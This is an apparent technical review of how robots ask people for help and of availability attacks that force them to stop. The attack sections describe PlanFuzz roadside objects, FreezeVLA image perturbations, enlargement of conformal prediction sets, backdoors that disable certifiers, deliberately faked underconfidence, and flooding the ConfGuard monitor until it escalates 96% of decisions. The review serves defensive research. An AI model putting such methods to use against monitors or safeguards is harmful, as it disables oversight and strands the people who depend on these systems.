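In the experiment with 318 people, the robot misjudged where to put the cargo in at least three of five cases. Some participants received a yes-or-no question about the robot's proposal and, if they said no, a second question about what to do instead. Others chose directly among the possible places.

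| Type of question | Right answers | Time to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice among options | 78% | 8.7 s |
| Yes or no | 54% | 15.9 s |

Someone who approved every proposal would have been right at most 40% of the time, so people corrected some of the robot's errors. They corrected many more when they had to choose for themselves. Roy and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no question takes more thought, because people first work out the best option and then compare it with the robot's.

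The result suits conformal prediction well, because a prediction set is already a list of options. A robot unsure about the object below the plant could offer "power strip", "shadow" and "something else" instead of asking whether it may pour. The last option matters because the right answer may be missing from the set. One drawback, Roy and colleagues point out, is that a list doesn't reveal the robot's mistaken belief. A yes-or-no question does, so it may give people a better idea of how far to trust the robot.

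Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study of pilots in icy conditions, in which wrong information from an automated aid did more damage when the aid recommended an action than when it only named the type of icing. However, in their own experiment with 56 engineering students, automation bias did not depend on how much of the work the aid did.

In Roy and colleagues' experiment, making the memory task harder did not noticeably reduce the share of right answers. This result and Ancker and colleagues' finding about busy clinicians make the evidence for overload weaker than one might expect. But neither study had a queue like the one in the San Francisco blackout, and the drone studies mentioned earlier found that very busy operators performed worse.

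### Questions that the robot does not need

Roy and colleagues also tested whether a supervisor might pay more attention to a robot that sometimes asks for advice it doesn't need. In an experiment with about 260 people, the robot always knew the best action. From time to time, the researchers hid the picture and asked which of three storage places was blocked. People whose robot asked questions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for those whose robot worked silently and 33% expected from guessing. The questions did not increase the workload that people reported.

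With the faulty robot, the benefit largely disappeared. Asking people to choose among options raised awareness only when the memory task was hardest, from 38% to 57%. With the easiest memory task, yes-or-no questions reduced awareness from 59% to 34%, no better than guessing.

Unneeded questions might therefore suit one person supervising one competent robot for a few minutes. In a large fleet, they would lengthen the queue of requests, and people might start treating them as false alarms. Roy and colleagues did not vary how often the robot asked, so their experiments don't show how frequent questions must be before they tire people instead of helping them.

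### Asking what the person sees

A robot can also ask its owner what they see before asking for approval. The owner has to look at the photo to answer "What is the object below the pot?" but can answer "May I pour?" without looking. This should help, since most people who accept wrong advice haven't checked it, but the evidence is indirect.

Reminders to check are not enough. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work with the same kind of unreliable aid. Neither the word "Verify" beside each instruction nor a rule that they must verify everything significantly reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. A question about what is in the photo differs from a reminder because nobody can answer it properly without looking. Jovchevski and colleagues propose other ways to deliberately slow operators down, such as tools that prompt them to reflect before they accept a recommendation.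 Such questions and prompts take time, which may be scarce when other robots are waiting.

The Austin car asked what was there, not whether it could proceed, and still received a wrong answer, so asking for an observation isn't enough by itself. Its question also combined two observations, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would have shown which observation the agent got wrong, and a car that was sure it faced a school bus could have questioned the agent's claim that it didn't.

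### Test cases and training

A company can mix recorded hazards with known answers into the stream of real questions, as long as no robot acts on the replies to them. The company can then measure how often people answer wrongly, and the practice may also reduce their errors. In the life-support experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, people who had seen a diagnostic aid fail during training were less likely to accept its diagnoses without checking. Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable operation did.

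Planting test hazards also makes hazards less rare among the requests. If 1 request in 51 involves a hazard and the company adds five test hazards, the share rises from 2% to 11%, for about 10% more work. People who match their responses to the share of true alarms might then look more closely. No experiment described here has tested this with robot operators, and they may learn to recognise the test cases.

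Teaching people about automation bias helps a little. In Skitka's second experiment, students who learned about it beforehand followed 2.6 of 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the usual training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. Such training may make people question a robot's proposals, but it does not seem to help them notice events the robot fails to report.

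### Second opinions

A robot could be designed to proceed only when two people both say it is safe. This helps much less if both might miss the same hazard, for example because the camera angle hides a bus's lights.

Skitka's second experiment compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds. In each pair, the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, and only the first could press the buttons, so the two shared the monitoring rather than making two separate judgments. People also tend to try less hard when they share a task. Skitka cites a study in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes as people working alone.

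A second agent should therefore answer without seeing the first reply, preferably from a different camera view. A second opinion doubles the human work, so it makes sense mainly for questions where wrongly answering "safe" could injure someone. Software could also provide the second opinion. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as the human testers did.

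### When should a robot reject an answer?

Waymo's driving software can reject advice from remote agents, but the car in Austin followed the wrong answer. The weight a robot should give an answer depends on how sure the robot already was. Suppose that an agent is wrong 10% of the time, whether the signals are on or off, and that the agent's errors are independent of the car's. If the agent says "No", Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the signals are on.

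| Car's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 99% | 92% | 55% |

A car that was 90% sure the bus's signals were active should still put the chance at about 50% after one "No". With children crossing the road, even a 10% chance is too high to drive on, so the car should stay put and ask someone else, or wait until the bus moves. The NTSB does not report how confident the Austin car was.

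A robot asks for help because it doubts its own perception, so if it overrules people whenever they disagree with it, it can remain frozen in front of a parked bus whose lights are off. The calculation also depends on calibrated confidence, which robots often lack. People may also take less care if they believe the robot will catch their mistakes. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors.

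A reasonable compromise is for the robot to obey "stop" from anyone at once, since waiting needlessly usually does less harm than moving when it isn't safe. If someone says "go" despite strong evidence of a hazard, the robot should ask a second person before obeying and tell them what it has detected, for example "I see two extended stop arms."

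## Can an attacker stop a robot by making it uncertain?

If a robot stops or asks for help when it is unsure, an attacker can keep it from working just by making it unsure. This is easier than making the robot do something dangerous, which requires getting a wrong action past the planner, the safety checker and perhaps a person. Security researchers call an attack that keeps a system from working an availability attack, or denial of service.

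Such attacks have worked on open-source driving software, learned robot controllers and image classifiers, though mostly in simulation or on stored images. Protesters have also stopped commercial robotaxis on the street with traffic cones.

### Why doubt is easier to cause than a chosen mistake

Suppose a household robot will water a plant only if its vision model is at least 75% confident that the object below the plant is a shadow rather than a power strip. The object is a shadow, and the model is 90% confident of that. An attacker can make the robot hesitate by pushing the confidence just below 75%, but would have to push it below 50% to make the model choose "power strip".

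Classifiers typically work with log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before they convert them to probabilities. The log-odds are 2.2 at 90%, 1.1 at 75% and 0 at 50%, so lowering confidence from 90% to a 75% cut-off takes half as large a shift as changing the label. A more cautious designer who raises the cut-off to 85%, where the log-odds are 1.7, makes the attack easier, because it then takes about a fifth of the shift needed to change the label.

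An attacker who only wants to stop a robot also has more targets. Making the robot take a specific wrong action usually depends on one particular object, but if the robot checks 40 objects in a kitchen, doubt about any of them may be enough to stop it.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack based on this principle. It makes tiny changes to an image that lower the model's confidence if its answer is right and raise it if the answer is wrong, without changing the answer. An ordinary attack must change the answer to succeed, so it generally needs a larger disturbance. This one partly succeeds as soon as the model is more confident in a single wrong answer than in a right one.

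The attack worked on four common ways of estimating uncertainty, in tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the strongest version, about 20% of one model's most confident answers were wrong. Accuracy stayed the same, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack. One version of the attack requires full knowledge of the model, while the other requires only the labels it outputs. Both require the right answer for each image, but an attacker who only wants to cause doubt could do without it by lowering the model's confidence in every answer.

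### Harmless objects beside the road

An attacker may be able to stop a robot without altering its images. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for ordinary objects that keep a driverless car from proceeding as planned even though they don't block its way. They assume the attacker can leave cardboard boxes or bicycles at the roadside, walk nearby or drive another car, but cannot tamper with the car's software or sensors.

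They tested three planners, the parts of a driving system that decide whether to continue, stop or change lanes. Two came from versions of Baidu's Apollo and one from Autoware, both open-source systems that can run on real cars.

Defining excessive caution was hard, because a car should stop for a box in its lane. Wan and colleagues wrote rules based on normal driving practice. One is that a car should keep going if every object near it is stationary and outside its lane. Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, adds objects that meet a rule's conditions and checks whether the planner stops the car anyway. It also measures how close each arrangement of objects brought the planner's code to a decision to stop, and keeps modifying the arrangements that came closest. PlanFuzz gives the planner the exact position of every object, so perception errors cannot explain the results.

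PlanFuzz found nine flaws, with at least one in each planner. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from ever changing lanes, and one could cause an emergency stop. Wan and colleagues attribute one flaw to a probable programming error and the other eight to overly cautious settings or rules, such as these:

- A planner adds a fixed safety margin around objects beside the road. In a narrow lane, the margins on both sides can leave less room than the car needs, so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked.
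- At a four-way stop, a planner waits for everyone who arrived first. It can include parked bicycles, which never leave.
- Before a lane change, a planner checks for cars in the new lane. It can count a car that is following behind in the old one.

The researchers then tested three of the flaws by running the complete driving software in a simulator. In one case, the car stopped on a clear road and was still stopped about 30 minutes later. An inspection of the code confirmed that the car would never start moving again.

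The physical test was more limited because Autoware did not drive the car. A person drove it past two objects in a car park with a laser scanner on board, and the researchers ran Autoware on the recordings. The software detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. This shows that the flaw also occurs with real sensor data. Wan and colleagues had no access to the planners of commercial robotaxis.

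They do describe a Waymo car that was stuck for more than 10 minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. It asked for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside team had to come. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspect the fault was in the planner but can't be certain.

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel did something similar on purpose, placing traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars to protest against the expansion of robotaxi services in San Francisco. The cars typically stopped and didn't move until someone removed the cone. Stopping was arguably reasonable, since an unknown object on the bonnet may block a car's sensors. The protests show that people without technical skills or access to the software can immobilise commercial cars, but not how often such attempts succeed.

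The planners' flaws are hard to fix because they come from safety margins. A smaller margin would leave an attacker less to exploit, but it might also let the car pass too close to a real obstacle. Wan and colleagues suggested a margin that shrinks at low speed, when the car needs less room, but did not test one.

### Images that immobilise a learned controller

Some robots have no separate planner and are controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *FreezeVLA* that small changes to the image can make such a robot stand still and ignore its instructions.

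The models have an output that means "finished" or "do nothing", and the FreezeVLA attack makes this output the most likely one. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask for, so FreezeVLA adjusts each image to work with 20 different instructions. It also repeatedly rewrites the instructions to find wordings that resist the attack, then adjusts the image to work with those too.

The table gives the share of images that froze each model. The attack could change each colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255.

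| Model | Random noise | Attack prepared for one instruction | FreezeVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpatialVLA | 0.0% | 20.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.8% |

With changes of a single step, the attack almost never worked on SpatialVLA, but with 8 steps its average success rate was above 95%.

These results come from four sets of simulated tasks. The attacker also needs complete knowledge of the model and control over the camera image, which is much more than using a cardboard box requires. However, all three models are open, so anyone can study them, and a robot that uses one unchanged would be more exposed than a robot with a secret model.

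FreezeVLA can work without making the model uncertain, because the model may assign a high probability to doing nothing. The attack exploits the fact that standing still is always a permitted action, so a safety checker that only looks for dangerous movements would not flag it.

A freeze can also last longer than a wrong movement. If an attack makes the arm move, the camera's view may change and the disturbance may stop working. When the robot freezes, the view stays the same, so the disturbance keeps working.

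### Larger prediction sets and forced abstention

An attacker can make a robot that uses conformal prediction ask more questions by enlarging its prediction sets. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to enlarge prediction sets. It raises the scores of wrong answers relative to the right one so that as many wrong answers as possible would enter the set. The attacker needs access to the model and the right answer, but doesn't need to know the target error rate.

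The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with ten possible labels, at a target error rate of 10%. They had trained all the models below on deliberately disturbed images, a defence called adversarial training. The rows differ in how the researchers created and used those images.

| Training method | Average set size, undisturbed images | Average set size, attacked images |
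| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 2.00 | 7.29 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.40 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 4.02 |
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.50 |
| BETA-AT | 7.06 | 7.34 |
| OPSA-AT (trained against this attack) | 1.24 | 3.11 |

The attack enlarged every model's sets, but by very different amounts. A robot that uses KnowNo would ask for help as soon as its set contained a second option, so a much smaller increase than most of these could be enough for an attacker.

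The sets still contained the right answer about 90% of the time, because Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images too. An engineer would normally calibrate a robot on unaltered examples. An attack could then enlarge the sets, but it could also push the right answer out of them, and Cresswell notes that attackers can aim for either result. The figures show that an attack can change the size of the sets, but they don't predict how often an attacked robot would ask for help.

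*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes attacks on a stricter kind of safeguard, a certifier, which tries to prove that no small change to an input could have altered the model's answer. If it finds no proof, the system abstains and turns to a fallback, such as a person. This protects against manipulated answers, but it also lets an attacker disable the system by making it abstain.

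This attack takes place during training. The attacker either supplies a model with a hidden weakness or adds manipulated examples to the training data. The model then behaves normally in tests, but when a chosen pattern appears in the input, the certifier can no longer prove that the answer is safe. With 1% of the training data manipulated, the share of answers that the certifier could prove safe fell by up to 95 percentage points. Existing defences against hidden weaknesses had little or no effect. The tests used datasets, and the attacker needs access to both the supply chain and the inputs.

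A model's owner can also create false uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows how a dishonest lender could train its model to report low confidence for certain applicants, then put them through a long review instead of refusing them. The model still gives the right answers, so an accuracy test doesn't reveal the manipulation. A delivery company could similarly make its robots report low confidence in neighbourhoods it doesn't want to serve.

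Rabanser and colleagues detect exaggerated uncertainty with a calibration check. A model that is right 95% of the time when it reports 60% confidence is underconfident. The check works only if the auditor's examples include the affected cases, so it probably wouldn't reveal a weakness triggered only by a secret pattern.

### A monitor that handed over 96% of decisions

The clearest measurement of how forced uncertainty affects a working system comes from industrial maintenance, not robotics. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) presents a defence for an agent that uses a language model to decide when machines need repair. The agent relies on an estimate of each machine's remaining life, calculated from sensor readings. An attacker who alters the readings can make a healthy machine appear close to failure, or a failing machine appear healthy.

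ConfGuard compares each new estimate of a machine's remaining life with the machine's recent history. Remaining life should never rise, and it can fall by at most one cycle per operating cycle. If an estimate breaks this rule by more than a set tolerance, ConfGuard passes the decision to a human planner. In tests on simulated data from 100 jet engines, it did so for only 2.7% of undisturbed readings. An attacker with one chance to cause an unnecessary repair unnoticed could do so on 4.6% of healthy readings, compared with 53% under a simpler monitor.

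Arunkumar and colleagues then reversed the attacker's goal, so that it tried to exceed the tolerance as often as possible instead of staying within it. ConfGuard passed 96% of decisions to people. The agent ordered nothing wrong, but it made few decisions itself. At an assumed $45 for each decision passed on, the cost of human time rose to an average of $43 per decision. In normal operation, the total cost per decision was $6.90, including some unnecessary repairs.

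The attack succeeded because the monitor worked as intended. A better detector wouldn't help as long as the system calls a person after every detection.

A robot arm or driverless car has different sensors and less time to decide, so the 96% figure may not apply. But a robot that refers every implausible reading to a person has the same weakness.

### Using up the people who answer

Forcing some robots to request help also affects robots that nobody has attacked, because they all share the same support team. In the earlier example with invented request rates, 3,000 robotaxis kept 50 of 70 agents busy. Suppose an attacker traps some of the cars, and each sends another request as soon as it gets an answer that doesn't free it. Each trapped car would then occupy one agent all the time, so trapping 20 cars, less than 1% of the fleet, would occupy all 20 spare agents.

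False help requests can also hide a real hazard. Suppose a team receives 51 requests an hour, one of which concerns a real hazard, and has time to answer all of them. If an attacker adds 204 false requests, the team can answer only a fifth of them. If it picks requests at random, the real one has a 20% chance of being answered within the hour. The share of requests that concern a real hazard also falls from 1 in 51 to 1 in 255, and people tend to take rare hazards less seriously when most alarms are false.

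Ranking help requests by expected harm helps if the false doubts an attacker creates seem minor. But the attacker may be able to choose what the robot is unsure about. If the robot is made to suspect that a child is in the road, its request will go to the front of the queue even if there is no child.

These examples are calculations. Wan, Lorenz, Arunkumar and their colleagues measured how often a system gave up, but not how well people coped with the requests. The San Francisco blackout showed that a surge of requests can overwhelm a real team, but no attack on the cars caused that surge.

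### Watching for unusual request rates

A company that knows how often its robots normally ask for help can notice an unusual increase. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that if a monitor is calibrated to escalate at most 5% of decisions for healthy machines, a much higher rate across the fleet suggests an attack. They propose a statistical test based on this comparison but haven't evaluated one.

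Such a test could be quick for the robotaxi fleet. At 50 independent requests a minute, the five-minute total would usually be about 220 to 280. Twenty trapped cars would raise it to about 350.

However, the company can't tell the cause from a high total, because a blackout would look much the same. It would also miss small attacks if it watched only the total, since one trapped car raises the rate from 50 requests a minute to 51. It therefore has to watch individual cars and places too. If several cars give up at the same spot, someone should check what is standing there.

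An attacker can also keep the rate of abstentions within the normal range. For a tenth of the engines in the ConfGuard tests, the monitor abstained from at least 7.6% of decisions without any attack. An attack that forced a rate of 7% on one of these engines would be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. The low rate would limit the damage, but the attack could continue for a long time.

### Limiting requests

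Limiting how often each robot can ask for help protects the rest of the fleet. If a car may ask only once every ten minutes, the 20 trapped cars occupy two agents on average instead of 20.

The designer must then decide what a robot does when it has used up its requests. If it stops, the attack has succeeded against that robot but doesn't spread to others. If it goes ahead without an answer, the limit creates a worse weakness, because an attacker could make the robot use up its requests on harmless situations and then present a real hazard. A robot that has reached its limit should therefore never treat the lack of an answer as permission to go ahead.

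A limit on help requests also affects robots with real problems. A car that has asked twice about a parked bicycle may have no requests left when it is in front of an ambulance. It would be safer to limit repeated questions about the same doubt and to keep some agents free for emergencies and for calls from police and firefighters. Arunkumar and colleagues also recommend a limit for each machine and a plan for overload, but they tested neither.

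### Cross-checking sensors

A second sensor can correct a disturbed one, but the result depends on what the robot does when the two disagree. Suppose that each sensor raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless scenes and misses 1% of hazards, and that their errors are independent.

| The robot stops if a hazard is reported by | False alarms | Misses | Sensors an attacker must disturb to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
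| The only sensor | 5% | 1% | One |
| Either of two sensors | 9.8% | 0.01% | One |
| Both of two sensors | 0.25% | 2.0% | Two |
| At least two of three sensors | 0.7% | 0.03% | Two |

A pessimistic designer would choose the second row because it has the fewest misses, but it lets an attacker stop the robot by disturbing either of two sensors. Adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote makes the attack harder and reduces both kinds of error compared with a single sensor. The extra sensor costs money, and the benefit shrinks if one disturbance, such as glare, affects several sensors at once.

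Cross-checking sensors doesn't help against real objects, because more sensors would only detect the same objects. The boxes in Wan and colleagues' tests were where the planner thought they were, and the cones were on the cars.

### Robust models can be more cautious all the time

Robust conformal prediction allows for the worst change an attacker could make to the input, up to a fixed limit, so that the right answer stays in the set. The robot can't identify which inputs an attacker has changed, so it has to make this allowance every time, and the sets grow even when nobody is attacking.

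The sets can grow extremely large. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) found that an earlier method produced useless sets on three image collections, including sets that contained every possible label. A robot with such sets would ask about everything, even without an attack. The earlier method's guarantee was also flawed in practice. The paper's own methods improved efficiency, which is higher when sets are smaller, by factors of up to 4.4, 5.5 and 16.9 on the three collections. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) also obtains smaller sets by calculating the worst case more precisely, and it extends the protection to tampering with the calibration data.

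A perfect version would protect against hidden errors, but it wouldn't limit how many wrong answers join the set, so an attacker could still make the robot ask questions.

Cresswell also cites a finding that adversarial training makes models less certain overall and enlarges their prediction sets on undisturbed images. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared a basic form of this training with two improved ones, TRADES and MART, which gave more right answers under attack but often produced larger sets.

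Bao and colleagues found the opposite order, with smaller sets for TRADES and MART than for PGD on undisturbed images. The two studies built their prediction sets differently, so an engineer can't assume that a training method will have the same effect on set size in another system. In Bao and colleagues' table, the sets for the PGD and BETA-AT models hardly grow under attack, but they were already large without it. A robot with either model might ask for help so often that an attacker could add few requests.

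Their own method, OPSA-AT, did much better, with the smallest sets both before and after the attack. But on a harder collection with 100 labels, its average set still grew from 8 labels to 32 under attack. The comparison doesn't include a model with ordinary training, so we can't tell how much caution OPSA-AT itself adds.

Attackers also adapt to defenses. In the ConfGuard tests, adversarial training reduced the success rate of a fixed attack, which aimed to cause unnecessary repairs, from 70% to 4%. An attacker who knew the defended model succeeded 49% of the time.

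### Is a forced stop less dangerous because people notice it?

Arunkumar and colleagues argue that forced abstention is "loud", meaning that an attacker who causes it alerts the operator that something is wrong. A hidden error can continue until it does serious damage.

The cost estimates support this argument for maintenance. When an attacker combined false sensor readings with misleading text, the unprotected agent's decisions cost $1,065 each on average, mainly because a missed failure counts as $50,000. Forced abstention cost $43 per decision. On those figures, a company should accept the risk of forced abstention to reduce the risk of manipulated decisions. But the estimate uses the same $45 cost for each decision passed to the planners, however many arrive at once. If the planners fall behind, a failing machine has to wait, and the estimate leaves out that harm.

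People may also see that a robot has stopped without suspecting an attack. Wang and colleagues note that people may think a frozen robot is on standby or has finished its task. Boxes at the roadside look like rubbish, and a company used to needless stops may record another one as ordinary over-caution. Noticing a stop does not end it either, as the Waymo stuck near the traffic cones showed.

Some attackers want people to notice. The San Francisco protesters, for example, stopped cars in public to draw attention to their cause.

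A conspicuous attack can still be serious, because the harm of a stop depends on where it happens. Wan and colleagues warn that an attacker could force a stop at a motorway exit or on the street outside a fire station. Because an attacker can pick the place and time where stopping does the most damage, a designer who estimates *S*, the harm of stopping, from ordinary stops will underestimate the harm of forced ones.

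## How can needless stops and questions be reduced without adding danger?

A less sensitive safety checker causes fewer needless stops but misses more real hazards. Joint models of robots and pedestrians, learned policies for asking for help, and better-worded questions avoid part of this trade-off. Instead of stopping, a robot can also look again, slow down, keep more distance or take a step that it can undo. Its designer can allocate the permitted risk to where it helps most and calibrate the robot for the conditions it works in, though all the remedies described here are safe only in the right circumstances.

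### Looking again

In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) distinguish missing facts from missing preferences. If a label faces away from the camera, the robot can move the camera and read it. If someone asks for "the medicine" and three boxes are in plain view, only that person knows which one they want.

The test used a robot arm with a camera mounted on it. After each image, a vision-language model decided whether to move the camera, ask the user or choose an object. Each method had one trial in each of nine tabletop scenes.

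| Method | Right object chosen | Questions in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves the camera, asks if necessary | 9 of 9 | 3 |
| Fixed camera, asks about one object at a time | 7 of 9 | 9 |
| Fixed camera, asks the user to pick from several | 7 of 9 | 8 |
| Fixed camera, never asks | 2 of 9 | 0 |

The two methods that asked from a fixed view failed when the requested box was out of sight, because their questions covered only visible objects. Moving the camera for a closer look also let the robot offer medicines by name instead of asking about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". But looking can be slow, and the robot needed 16 new views to find the volume number on a book. The scenes contained no hazards, so the worst outcome was getting the wrong box or book.

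A robot also has to detect when it needs another look. Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, put the same question to a vision-language model in five wordings, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?" If the answers conflict, the robot moves in the direction the model suggests and tries again. If they agree, the model must still confirm that the view is good enough. In 100 household trials, the robot completed 88% of tasks, compared with 76% for a system that handles unexpected situations but doesn't look again. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the second look may not account for the whole gain.

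The method limits the number of extra views and accepts the majority answer once it has used them up. That is reasonable for a cup on a table, but a robot that still can't tell whether it is about to pour water on a power strip should stop or ask.

Conformal prediction can help a robot decide when it has seen enough, so that it doesn't waste time looking further. In *Explore until Confident*, Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024) had a robot explore simulated homes to answer questions such as whether a curtain was closed. At each step, the robot ruled out answers outside its prediction set, and it stopped when only one was left. To answer 58% of questions correctly, it used about 71% of the permitted steps, while a rule based on an uncalibrated score of each view's relevance needed 85%. Another rule relied on the model's confidence in its answer and often stopped the robot too early, because that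 confidence could be high even when the camera faced an empty wall.

Even when the robot used every permitted step, it answered only about 60% of questions correctly. Most of the errors occurred because the model misread views that contained the answer, and more looking doesn't correct that.

A robot can learn an object's weight, roughness or softness only by touching it, according to the 2016 survey *Interactive Perception*. But touching is a poor choice when the suspected hazard is a live cable. In *When to Make a Decision*, da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues (2026) propose a robot that chooses among looking, handling objects, asking and acting by weighing how much each would reduce its uncertainty against its drawbacks and risks. They have not tested it yet.

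### A knife or a spatula?

Suppose a robot is clearing a kitchen worktop. It puts spatulas in a low drawer that children can open and knives in a block out of their reach. One object is half-covered by a cloth, and the robot's calibrated estimate is that it is a knife with probability 0.3. The costs, in minutes of someone's time, are:

- 100 for putting a knife in the low drawer, which allows for the chance of an injury
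- 5 for stopping, because someone has to finish the job later
- 2 for asking a person, who always answers correctly
- 0.2 for a second look from the other side

After the second look, the robot uses the drawer if its detector reports a spatula and asks if it reports a knife. With a detector that identifies both objects correctly 99% of the time, the expected cost is

0.2 + (0.3 × 0.01 × 100) + (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01) × 2 = 1.1 minutes

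The middle term is the cost of knives that the detector mistakes for spatulas, and the last is the cost of questions.

| Choice | Expected cost per object | Questions per 1,000 objects | Knives in the drawer per 1,000 objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed as if it were a spatula | 30 minutes | 0 | 300 |
| Stop | 5 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 2 minutes | 1,000 | 0 |
| Second look, 95% accurate | 2.3 minutes | 320 | 15 |
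| Second look, 99% accurate | 1.1 minutes | 304 | 3 |

The second look is the best choice only if the detector is more than about 96% accurate. With a 95% accurate detector, the object still has a 2.2% chance of being a knife after the detector reports a spatula. Using the drawer would then lose 2.2 minutes on average, more than a question would, so the robot might as well ask at once.

The best choice also depends on how much harm a misplaced knife would do. With the 99% accurate detector, the robot should look again if the harm is equivalent to between about 3 and 400 minutes. It should just use the drawer if the harm is smaller, and ask without looking if it is larger. If nobody is available to answer, the alternative is a 5-minute stop, and even the 95% accurate look is worthwhile at 3.3 minutes.

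The second look removes 70% of the questions but adds some danger, since three knives per 1,000 objects end up in the drawer. The engineer can reduce that number by letting the robot proceed only when the detector is very confident, but the robot will then ask more questions. The detector's accuracy also has to hold for objects that were unclear at first sight. A detector that is 99% accurate on ordinary photographs may do much worse on those objects, particularly if the cloth still covers the blade from the new angle.

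### Slowing down, keeping away and taking reversible steps

Slowing down gives a robot more time to look. Suppose a driverless car takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². It needs about 21 m to stop from 50 km/h, but only 7 m from 25 km/h. If it detects an unclear object 40 m ahead, it has 1.4 seconds to decide whether to brake when travelling at 50 km/h, and 4.8 seconds at 25 km/h. The extra time helps only if the car learns more about the object, and a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. Slowing down can also turn into freezing, as it did for the cafeteria planner that only adjusted its speed.

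Keeping more distance also takes time. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) proves that, with its planner, a larger safety margin can never get the robot to its goal in fewer steps, because every path that satisfies a larger margin also satisfies a smaller one. The planner therefore uses its more accurate predictor, which allows smaller margins, where doing so improves safety most, and a simpler one elsewhere to save computing. The delivery robot that Aslam and colleagues tested also took longer when it kept more distance in busier scenes.

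A robot that is unsure can still make progress by taking a step it can reverse. If it can't tell what is below the plant, it can carry the watering can to the windowsill and look from there before pouring anything. It then needs to check the result of each step before taking the next. In simulated household tasks, Oloo and colleagues made actions fail at random, with grasping and cutting failing half the time. The robot completed 66.5% of tasks when it checked conditions both before and after each action, 53.0% when it checked only afterwards and 41.5% when it checked only beforehand.

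That experiment supports frequent checks, but it didn't compare reversible steps with irreversible ones. A check after the robot cuts a lemon can reveal a failed cut but can't undo one in the wrong place. The robot therefore needs to gather its evidence before any step it can't reverse.

All these milder actions have to be harmless themselves. When the Cruise robotaxi pulled over as a precaution, it dragged the woman who was underneath it.

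### One risk allowance for the whole plan

Some stops happen because a checker applies the same strict limit to every object, including those that pose almost no risk. Suppose a designer accepts a 1% chance of any collision during a task in a kitchen with 40 objects. An equal split allows each object 0.025%, so the checker rejects a path with a 0.3% chance of touching one chair. But if 38 of the objects are far from the path and carry a risk of 0.001% each, their total is only 0.038%. The other two can then be allowed 0.48% each, and the checker can accept the path without raising the overall limit.

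Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, explain the idea with a racing car. A driver who wants to finish quickly without hitting a wall should drive close to the wall at the corner, where it shortens the route, and stay well away on the straight, where being close gains nothing. If Δ is the permitted risk for the whole plan and δᵢ the share given to constraint *i*, the planner may choose any shares that satisfy

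δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ

The chance that at least one constraint fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the plan stays within Δ even if the failures are related.

They compared equal and optimised shares in 100 simulated runs, each with ten time steps and a randomly placed obstacle. The permitted risk was 1%.

| Method | Actual chance of failure | Cost of the path | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
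| Equal shares | 0.02% | 0.726 | 0.4 s |
| Optimised shares | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 s |

Optimised shares reduced control effort by 8%, but the actual chance of failure was about 44 times as high as with equal shares. The method stays within the risk limit but uses nearly all of it. A designer who chose a 1% limit while relying on the extra margin that equal shares provide would need to choose a lower limit when switching to optimised shares. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) found the same pattern in simulations with a 3% limit, where equal shares left most of the allowed risk unused.

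An 8% saving in effort is modest, but sharing risk matters more when equal limits leave the robot with no path at all. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) describes a planner for this case. When a point on a path exceeds its share of the allowed risk, the planner gives it unused allowance from other points. An earlier method could improve a path only if that path already met every limit, so it couldn't help find a first one.

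Conformal planners for moving obstacles could also benefit from not splitting the error rate equally among time steps. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) notes, for a robot that balances on a ball, that an equal split enlarges the safety regions. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead lets its planner use several confidence levels while it searches for the fastest path.

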